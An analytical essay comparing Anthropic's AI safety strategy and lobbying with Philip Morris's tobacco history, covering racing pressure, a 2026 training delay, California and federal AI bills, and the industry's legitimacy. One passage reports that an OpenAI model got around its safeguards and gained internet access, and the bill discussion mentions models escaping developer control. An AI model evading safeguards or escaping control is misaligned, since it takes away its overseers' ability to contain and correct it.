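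OpenAI has been more open about its response to other rivals. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That December, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own, and GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. So a new competitor can make OpenAI hurry, but OpenAI would have had reasons to hurry even without Anthropic.

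Hurrying can cut into safety work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months, partly because of competition. The report did not single out Anthropic.

Anthropic's influence is easier to see in what its rivals build. In February 2025 it released an early version of Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run programs largely by itself. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Such tools speed up AI research, which gives some support to Zarkesh's view that Anthropic pushed its rivals towards AI that improves itself. But programming was an obvious market, and an OpenAI model had powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, since 2021.

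Launch dates are weaker evidence than they seem that competition speeds up AI development. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new programming models within minutes of each other, which shows that they watch each other closely. But a company can hold a finished model for a few weeks to spoil a rival's announcement, while training a new one takes longer.

### Faster progress in 2026

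According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that by November 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. That increase makes it hard to describe Anthropic as merely keeping up with its competitors.

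The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic sped up anyone else. OpenAI's progress in pretraining also accelerated in early 2026, and the simplest explanation is that both companies had begun to use AI heavily in their research. OpenAI's perplexity figures show no obvious change after Claude 3 came out in March 2024, which is slight evidence against a large effect from Anthropic, though they don't measure progress in the later stages of training.

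Faster research may also increase racing pressure. Gan finds that three labs put 95% of their computing power into research, instead of 50%, if a full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months instead of 18 and the market rewards a head start just as much. Waiting an extra month avoids less danger when the takeoff is shorter.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run so that it could improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if the work was not going well enough by January.

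Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's numbers, a six-week delay would do a lab little commercial harm. If one of three equal labs finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Losing that many researchers may slow the company more than the six-week pause does.

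Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The race models predict this gap, since a lab can accept a much longer delay when its rivals have to wait too.

Investors did not treat the delay as bad news. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption may also have helped. But if investors do reward a company for slowing down, the delay is less of a sacrifice than it seems and should be easier for rivals to copy. That would make it weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity but better evidence for the race to the top.

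In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but thought it didn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants American labs to pause as soon as possible while their government tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

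OpenAI stopped before Anthropic did, delaying training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet, as Lotz reports. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing adjustable limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call to slow down, according to Fudenberg and Koh. None of this shows that Anthropic slowed a rival, because the statements required little of the people who made them and OpenAI's September delay followed a failure of its own.

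### Evidence that could settle the question

Rivals' internal plans would be the best evidence. If OpenAI had moved a scheduled training run or release after an unexpected announcement from Anthropic, its employees would probably have given the reason in emails. Historians of the cigarette industry have such documents because courts forced the companies to hand them over decades after the events.

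Embedded evaluators could provide something similar much sooner. They could record when each lab starts and finishes training a model, and how many days it spends on safety tests before release. If those tests regularly got shorter after a strong release from Anthropic, but not at other times, racing pressure would be the likely cause. The labs could publish these dates without revealing how they build their models.

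The current delay is another test, because Anthropic's rivals know it will not start pretraining its next model before January. If OpenAI or Google brings a large training run forward to take advantage of this, Anthropic's restraint will have slowed the race by less than the six weeks suggest. If one of them postpones a run it had already scheduled, without an incident or a government order to explain it, that will be much better evidence of Amodei's race to the top than a dozen similar policy documents.

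## Whether public rules discipline the company or the company shapes the rules

Philip Morris International has helped to halve cigarette sales in Japan while selling more cigarettes in Egypt. People who think public rules decide the outcome would expect this, because they believe a company sells whatever taxes, sales bans and advertising rules make profitable. In their view, even a cynical company will help adult smokers switch if the government taxes cigarettes heavily and lets them buy something cleaner. Without either policy, they expect a sincere company to go on selling cigarettes because its competitors would sell them anyway.

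The same reasoning applies to AI. A law that binds every lab would let a careful lab stay careful without falling behind, and would force the others to take similar care. Without such a law, competition pushes a careful lab to weaken its promises, as it did with Anthropic's promise to pause. On this view, Anthropic's sincerity matters much less than whether such a law exists.

But companies help write the rules. They know more about their products than officials do, and officials may be more willing to listen to a company with a reputation for responsibility. American tobacco law has examples of rules restraining a company and of a company shaping the rules.

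### The American test for a safer cigarette

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Companies had sold "light" cigarettes for decades, and lawmakers did not want them to decide what counted as safer. A company now needs an FDA order before it can tell customers that a tobacco product is less harmful or exposes them to less of a toxic substance.

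Under the law, a product sold with a claim about disease must both reduce harm to individual users and benefit the population as a whole. The FDA judges harm to users by how people actually use the product, so light cigarettes would have failed the first requirement.

Claims that a product reduces exposure face an easier test, meant for products too new for long-term studies. The company must show that exposure falls substantially, that less disease is reasonably likely to follow, and that customers won't mistake the claim for proof of lower risk. The FDA must still expect the population to benefit, and its order allowing the claim lasts at most five years.

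The population requirement works like the break-even test. If a product does a fifth as much harm as smoking, the harm to four users who would otherwise have used no tobacco cancels the benefit of one smoker switching completely.

In December 2016, Philip Morris International applied to make claims for IQOS. An FDA advisory committee recommended against letting the company market IQOS as a reduced-risk product (Tobacco Tactics, *PMI Promotion of IQOS Using FDA MRTP Order*). In April 2019, the FDA allowed the company to sell IQOS without any such claim and strictly limited its marketing of the product on websites and social media (Gromov 2020, *FDA Completes Scientific Review, Authorizes Reduced Exposure Marketing for IQOS*).

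On 7 July 2020 the FDA let the company say that IQOS heats tobacco without burning it, that this greatly reduces the production of harmful chemicals, and that smokers who switch completely reduce their exposure to them. But it found that IQOS did not meet the standard for a reduced-risk claim (Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Grants IQOS Exposure Claim*). It also required the company to keep studying how people used IQOS after the claim appeared.

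Manila Bulletin's *US FDA authorizes marketing of IQOS as a Modified Risk Tobacco Product* (2020), a report for readers in the Philippines, quotes Philip Morris International calling the decision "a historic public health milestone". The FDA had judged the likely effect on Americans, under American marketing limits, but the company could publicize the decision anywhere.

US sales have provided little evidence about the FDA's prediction. IQOS was on sale in only a few areas when a patent dispute with a rival led to an import ban in November 2021. The FDA authorised exposure claims for a newer version, IQOS 3, during the ban in March 2022, but IQOS did not return to the US market until 2025.

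The FDA has treated the company's other products differently. In 2019 it let Swedish Match advertise General Snus as carrying a lower risk of lung cancer, heart disease and several other diseases than cigarettes, because decades of Swedish health records supported the claim. Philip Morris International acquired that permission when it bought Swedish Match. In January 2025 the FDA allowed 20 ZYN nicotine pouch products to stay on the market, but the company had to apply separately to advertise them as safer. These decisions followed the evidence for each product, as people who trust rules would hope.

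### Britain's approach to e-cigarettes

British governments let companies sell e-cigarettes without first proving that the products would benefit the whole population. Manufacturers must notify the medicines regulator and keep to limits on nicotine strength and tank size. They can't advertise on television or in newspapers, or claim that a product helps people quit unless it has a medicine licence.

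In England, the government itself tells smokers that vaping is less harmful. In 2015 Public Health England, then a government agency, published a review estimating that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. In 2023 the government announced free vaping kits for up to a million smokers. Smokers therefore didn't have to rely on a cigarette company for health advice, which would have given the company authority to speak about health.

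Britain later had to correct the policy. In surveys by Action on Smoking and Health, the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who vaped rose from 3.3% in 2021 to 7.6% in 2023, as cheap disposable e-cigarettes became popular. The government banned disposables in June 2025.

Between 2011 and 2022, the share of adults who smoked fell by almost the same amount in the United Kingdom (from 20.2% to 12.9%) and the United States (from 19.0% to 11.6%). This is evidence against the claim that rules decide everything. The declines may have been similar partly because American shops sold huge numbers of e-cigarettes without the FDA's permission, so the products available to smokers differed less than the laws did.

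### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Cigarette companies fought the FDA's first attempt to regulate them in the 1990s, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco. But in 1999 Philip Morris had begun an internal Regulatory Strategy Project to get FDA regulation on its own terms, according to *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, an article by PR Watch, a group that monitors corporate public relations. By 2004 both Philip Morris and major health groups supported identical bills in the House and Senate (Givel, 2005).

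McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used internal documents to study why the company supported regulation. They found that its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. Supporting regulation let it present itself as a reasonable maker of a risky product. They warned that this could make people think its cigarettes were becoming safer, and eventually protect it from lawsuits.

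The company had reason to expect the first of these effects. In its own market research, 63% of the public felt that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation* (2005). Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher at Boston University, drew the harshest conclusion in his blog post *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005). Other health advocates accepted the company's support because they thought the FDA's new powers were worth having, regardless of who else wanted them.

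The documents are good evidence of motive, but the provisions matter more, because a law can serve the public even if one of its backers wanted it for selfish reasons. Philip Morris then had about half the American cigarette market. Its main American rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

| Provision of the 2009 Act | Whom it helped or hurt |
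|---|---|
| Limits on advertising | Helped Marlboro, which every smoker knew, and hurt brands trying to win its customers |
| Cigarettes on sale by February 2007 could stay, while newer products needed review | Helped all the established companies |
| Ban on clove and other flavours, but not menthol | Hurt Indonesian clove cigarettes and spared the big American menthol brands |
| No power to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero | Helped every cigarette company |
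| Power to cut nicotine to a very low level | Threatened every cigarette company, and the largest most |
| Ban on words such as "light" without an FDA order | Hurt Philip Morris, which renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold |
| Fees based on market share | Cost Philip Morris the most |

PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* argued that the proposed rules gave Philip Morris many, and probably most, of the measures it preferred. That seems fair, but the company never gained a monopoly. Fifteen years later, its share of American cigarette sales was a little under half.

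The requirement to review new products had a larger effect on outsiders. The FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016 and by July 2025 had authorised 39 e-cigarette products from four companies, three of which were owned by cigarette makers. Small firms had applied to sell millions of products and failed. The law also delayed Philip Morris International, which had separated in 2008 from the American company that lobbied for the law. It waited more than two years for permission to sell IQOS.

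### How to recognise capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated company more than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual result, because companies care far more than most voters about the rules for their industry, which voters hardly notice. In 1983 Bruce Yandle added that the most durable rules often have both moral and self-interested supporters. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both Baptists and the bootleggers who got the Sunday trade. Tobacco regulation had a similar pair of supporters in health groups and Philip Morris.

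A company can benefit from a rule without having captured anyone. If a rule punishes carelessness, a careful company ought to do better under it. Outsiders can learn more by checking:

- who bears the cost, and whether the company already does what the rule requires;
- who is kept out, such as small firms that can't afford to comply;
- what the company opposed, especially in private.

The last is usually the most informative, since a company loses little by supporting a rule that it would meet anyway.

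### Anthropic in California

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. An early version would have let the state sue a developer for poor precautions before anyone was harmed.

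That July, Anthropic asked for changes that would remove most enforcement before harm occurred and cancel a planned new state agency. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe good safety practices, so the law should let companies choose their methods and hold them responsible for the results. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

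Anthropic was more favourable to SB 1047 than its main rivals, but it also helped weaken the bill. Its objection to enforcement before any harm had occurred looks like self-interest, because that was the part of the bill most likely to stop a company from releasing a model. Its argument that the science was immature was reasonable, but it fits badly with the company's warnings that some AI disasters could be irreversible.

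California's 2025 law, SB 53, left out most of what Anthropic had disliked. It relies on disclosure, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published most of what the law requires, so compliance cost it little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 20 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's April 2026 rate.

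The rules mostly exempt small firms, which is strong evidence against the usual form of capture, in which a large company uses expensive rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei made this point in October 2025, after David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A draft presidential order the next month blamed state AI laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The order was also meant to find ways to override those laws, so the people who accused Anthropic of capture were not asking for tougher regulation.

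Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Bores was right about the coverage, and Anthropic was citing possible harm to small companies to argue against a rule that covered only large ones.

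Amodei (2026) later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates made modest requests because AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology to most policymakers. They asked for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs, which he writes weren't enough but felt like "all that was possible". That explains the weakness of SB 53 fairly well, but it explains less about SB 1047, which the legislature passed.

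### The government takes two models away

The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, which a regulator captured by the company would not have done. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

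The order and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in February show that the company had not captured the executive branch. Anthropic may still have been trying to shape the law elsewhere, and the order gave it a new reason to try. The order was also a poor example of public rules disciplining a company. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the action against one of the models, Fable 5, ad hoc and thinks it permanently damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal power to take a model down at once, with the company able to challenge the decision quickly in court.

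### The draft bill

Several groups were proposing federal AI laws that summer. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that covered incident reports, whistleblowers and independent checks and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its limits on the states. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July.

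Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). It then gave some congressional offices a confidential bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

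"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for this kind of danger. A model with a 2% chance of causing a million deaths sometime in the next few years would kill 20,000 people on average, but a judge might well not call that risk imminent. The summer's attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it might not have qualified either, although many people saw it as a warning.

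Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

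The draft also let outside evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but labs could choose and pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

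Good evidence from outside AI supports this worry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less.

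Cigarette companies had already shown why a weak federal law can be worse than none. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. The next year Congress passed a law that required only a mild warning on packets and, for several years, barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. The companies later cited federal warning laws in their defence when smokers sued. Anthropic's draft was more demanding than the 1965 law, but it would have let only Congress, not the Commerce Department, set or raise safety standards as models improved.

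By these tests, the draft looks much more like capture than SB 53 does. It would have required little new from Anthropic, which was already arranging outside evaluations, and would have protected the company from the kind of order it received in June. But it would not have kept out small companies, and it would have given OpenAI and Google the same protection. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That motive is understandable, but the draft would also have protected a reckless lab.

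### Anthropic's explanations

A spokesperson first defended the draft, saying it represented "sensible policies" that Anthropic had been proposing since June (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz reprints.

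Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see how Anthropic's ideas might look as a bill, and the draft did not include everything the company would like to become law. He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California's laws. He said Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the government's blocking power, but not to set the bar so high that the government never used it.

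He also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model, unless an order like June's would not count as a suspension.

Cimino had compared the blocking power to emergency action against dangerous workplaces, where the government also goes to court. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, pointing out that a court can stop a workplace danger before the employer has had a hearing, and that workplace accidents are not permanent disasters for everyone. He also thinks the bill a company circulates is what it is asking for, even if the company would privately like more.

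In December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). If so, the draft is weaker evidence of his own intentions. But it also means that his essays are an unreliable guide to what his company asks for in private, and the draft matters more than the essays because Congress votes on bills.

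### The Accord and the five principles

On 29 September, while the draft was still secret, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

- controls on models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems;
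- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord places almost no new burden on Anthropic, because the company had promised more two weeks earlier. It also sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. It could still do harm if Congress treated it as a substitute for a law, although its text leaves room for one.

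Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. Amodei proposes that a federal law should include at least five things:

1. risk assessments by developers;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. a way to govern the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

He now says that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. He also opposes any weakening of liability, so a company that followed the law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes both passages and agrees with them. The October draft treated the states very differently. The outcry over the leak probably contributed to the change, which suggests that critics can discipline a safety-branded company by comparing its lobbying with its public statements.

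The first three principles would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, because it has already started following them. But the wait required by the speed limit would do the most harm to whichever lab benefits most from using its own models to build the next ones. Given how much METR thinks AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, that could well be Anthropic. However, Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

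Making every lab wait equally long could still help the leader keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Who sets the limits and who can change them therefore matters most for Amodei's fifth principle. If a public agency controlled the limits, using measurements that the labs didn't choose, Anthropic could lose its lead under a rule it had asked for.

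Amodei calls the five principles an early outline. The October draft, which has no speed limit, is still the only full federal bill that Anthropic is publicly known to have written.

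## Whether it makes the industry respectable and divides its critics

People who would normally avoid a dangerous industry may make an exception for its most careful company. The legitimacy effect occurs when they then grow more comfortable with the whole industry, which helps the careful company's rivals too. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) defines a company's legitimacy as the public's general sense that its behavior meets shared standards. Recruits, investors, scientists, regulators and the public each judge this for themselves, so a company can win over some of them without the others.

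A legitimacy effect would increase g in the break-even formula, because it would bring in people and money that the industry would not otherwise have attracted.

### Winning people over in tobacco

Cigarette companies have had trouble telling even their own staff what good they do. Between 2000 and 2002, a group of Philip Morris executives tried to work out the company's value to society. McDaniel and Malone report that the executives considered apologising for the past and changing how the company sold cigarettes. They dropped these ideas and decided that the company's value was the money it earned for shareholders.

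Philip Morris International's plan to replace cigarettes won over Derek Yach, who had led the World Health Organization's work on tobacco. A meeting in Switzerland convinced him that the company had really changed course, according to *The sheep's clothing of tobacco giant Philip Morris*, an article by SEATCA, an alliance of Southeast Asian anti-smoking groups. "Perhaps I am naive," he wrote in his memoir.

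Investors have been divided. In 2016, the year Philip Morris International announced its smoke-free goal, the French insurer AXA said it would sell about €1.8 billion of tobacco investments. In 2020, Philip Morris International joined the Dow Jones Sustainability Index for North America.

The company has also tried to reach doctors. In 2024 its website said it supported "independent" courses on harm reduction for health professionals, according to *Historical and political context for Philip Morris International's continuing medical education courses* (Glantz, 2025). After readers protested, Medscape, a website for doctors, removed courses that the company had funded. *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development* points out that, under the guidelines to the WHO's tobacco treaty, universities and professional bodies should refuse the industry's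 money, even if it arrives indirectly.

Ling and a colleague studied a British programme that ran from 1972 to 1991, in which officials openly worked with cigarette companies on less harmful cigarettes. The programme gave the companies a reason to keep meeting health officials. Over roughly the same period, the share of British adults who smoked fell from about 45% to 30%. It might have fallen faster without the programme, but nobody has shown that it would have.

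The best evidence concerns the public. Around 2000, Philip Morris ran television advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about not smoking. In a 2006 study, Melanie Wakefield and colleagues compared how often these aired in different places with surveys of about 100,000 American students. Where the advertisements aired more often, older teenagers saw smoking as less harmful and were more likely to say they would smoke in future. The effects were small, and other differences between places could explain some of them. For most of the other channels, there is evidence of what the companies wanted but not of any effect.

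### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris's intentions are unusually well documented. A 1995 presentation, apparently by its vice president Ellen Merlo, described the declining social acceptability of smoking as possibly the company's biggest challenge. The company responded with Project Sunrise, a plan meant to run until 2006.

Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues for the company, explained in a 1996 memo how to weaken the anti-smoking movement. He wanted the company to collect information about anti-smoking groups, befriend the "moderate" ones, reduce the movement's funding and damage its leaders' credibility. Another 1996 document, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, described one of the aims as driving "a wedge between various anti groups".

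Philip Morris planned to offer to work with some anti-smoking groups on laws against selling cigarettes to children. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the partnership. If it refused, the company could say the group's real aim was prohibition. Other activists would probably attack any group that accepted, and the movement would spend its time on that argument. The company also risked little by making the offer, because such laws had not reduced teenage smoking much.

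An internal presentation implied that the company had gone beyond planning and had already encouraged a federal investigation of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group. The surviving record is incomplete, and executives may have written less down after the 1998 legal settlements because they knew outsiders would read their files.

It is much harder to tell whether the plan worked. The movement did split over FDA regulation, when the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids backed the same bill as Philip Morris, while Michael Siegel attacked it. This looks like the split Slavitt wanted, but the bill had real advantages and faults, so people who had never heard from the company could have disagreed about it just as strongly.

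The movement also kept winning. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 25% in 1995 to 21% in 2006. At the end of 2000, no state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, but ten years later 25 did. Project Sunrise may have slowed this progress, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### A phrase from public health

"Harm reduction" was a public health term before cigarette companies used it. Company documents suggest that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco took it from the Institute of Medicine's 2001 report and used it heavily. The phrase let them describe their new products in their critics' language, which they hoped would get them back into meetings with officials.

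*Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of the two companies' press releases and annual reports from 2011 to 2021, found that neither used the phrase consistently. They more often argued that they had the money and skills to solve the problem, and that smokers should be free to choose. So a critic who objects only to the phrase will miss much of the companies' case.

*Heated tobacco products* places IQOS in a long series of attempts by cigarette companies to present themselves as partners in reducing harm. Earlier products such as Premier, Eclipse and Accord sold badly. The paper describes the strategy as a way to undermine tobacco control that could set health advocates against each other.

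But the companies didn't create that disagreement. Michael Russell was arguing for cleaner nicotine in 1976, and the Royal College of Physicians later reached a similar view without the industry's help. Even Tobacco Tactics' *Harm Reduction*, written by some of the industry's most determined critics, accepts that toxins other than nicotine cause most of the harm. Philip Morris International benefits from the dispute, but health advocates would continue it if the company closed.

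### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Yach launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a charity to fund research on ending smoking. Philip Morris International promised it $960 million over twelve years. The WHO refused to work with it from the start.

The Foundation tried again in early 2019, with an open letter asking the WHO's Executive Board to consider how the two organizations could work together. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, turned the Foundation down and advised governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*. The deans of 17 American and Canadian public health schools had already said they would not take its money.

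Other researchers did accept grants. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) examined what the Foundation published and funded. In this work, some writers blamed health officials for neglecting adult smokers, and some blamed journalists for misleading stories about nicotine. The surveys covered whether people smoked after meals or with coffee but included little about advertising or packaging, so even accurate results could leave out the company's part in the problem. The study did not measure whether any of this changed readers' minds or government policy.

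Philip Morris International ended its agreement with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in October 2023 with a final payment of $140 million. The Foundation had received $407 million in all, about 42% of the original pledge, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. In May 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it did not seek or accept money from tobacco companies. Its new president, Cliff Douglas, had spent much of his career fighting the industry. He said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World unveils new name, logo and website* (2024).

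A charity that already has the money is harder to influence than one waiting for the next payment, so the change was more than cosmetic. But the foundation's funds still come mostly from Philip Morris and the returns from investing its money, and the bylaws do not bar it from taking more. It had $115.4 million left at the end of 2025. WHO repeated its refusal in *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) and said the group's work supported an industry strategy to mislead the public.

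Philip Morris International spent $407 million without winning the WHO's approval, if that was its aim. The money may have had more effect on individual scientists and in countries where research funding is scarce, but the published evidence mostly covers who received grants and what they wrote.

### When the industry's scientist is right

Refusing to deal with anyone who takes tobacco money also has a drawback. In June 2019 the *Journal of the American Heart Association* published a paper by Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz that linked e-cigarettes to heart attacks. Brad Rodu, a University of Louisville professor whose research tobacco companies had funded, looked at the same government survey data. He found that many of the vapers who had suffered heart attacks did so before they started vaping.

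The journal's editors asked for a new analysis, did not get it by their deadline, and retracted the paper in February 2020 because they thought its conclusion was unreliable. If they had ignored Rodu because of his funding, the error would probably have stood longer.

Rules against industry money can also exclude sound research. In 2021 the *European Respiratory Journal* retracted a study of COVID-19 patients in Mexico because two of its authors had not disclosed tobacco links, one of them through a group that the Foundation had funded. The editors did not say that the results were wrong. Readers were entitled to know about the links, but the journal could have disclosed them in a correction and left the data in the literature.

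The history of industry science still justifies extra suspicion. The BMJ has refused research funded by tobacco companies since 2013, and journals with this policy don't have to guess which studies are honest. Rodu's case suggests a narrower rule for criticism and reanalysis. The survey data were open, so other researchers could check his point without having to trust him, which they can't do with a company trial whose data are private.

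### Safety researchers and their funders

Anthropic has recruited some of the people best placed to criticise it. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members came to see AI as one of the biggest risks. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity linked to the movement, recommended jobs at Anthropic. The company now has more than 5,000 employees.

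Some of these people would have worked at a frontier lab anyway. The founders came from OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety teams before Anthropic existed. Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. For people like Leike, Anthropic mainly changed which lab they worked for.

Others, such as Evan Hubinger, came from outside the industry. Hubinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned against building superintelligence, and might have stayed there or gone to a university if Anthropic had not existed. But a safety researcher may do more good inside a lab than outside it, and that has to be weighed against the loss of independent criticism. Nobody has surveyed enough of these researchers to say how many Anthropic drew into the industry.

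Anthropic's first investors came from the same community. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, led its first round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Tallinn has since written that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but that investors known for caring about safety may have helped them recruit. If so, these investors mainly contributed their reputations. At least one person offered shares, the computer scientist Wei Dai, declined partly to avoid signaling approval.

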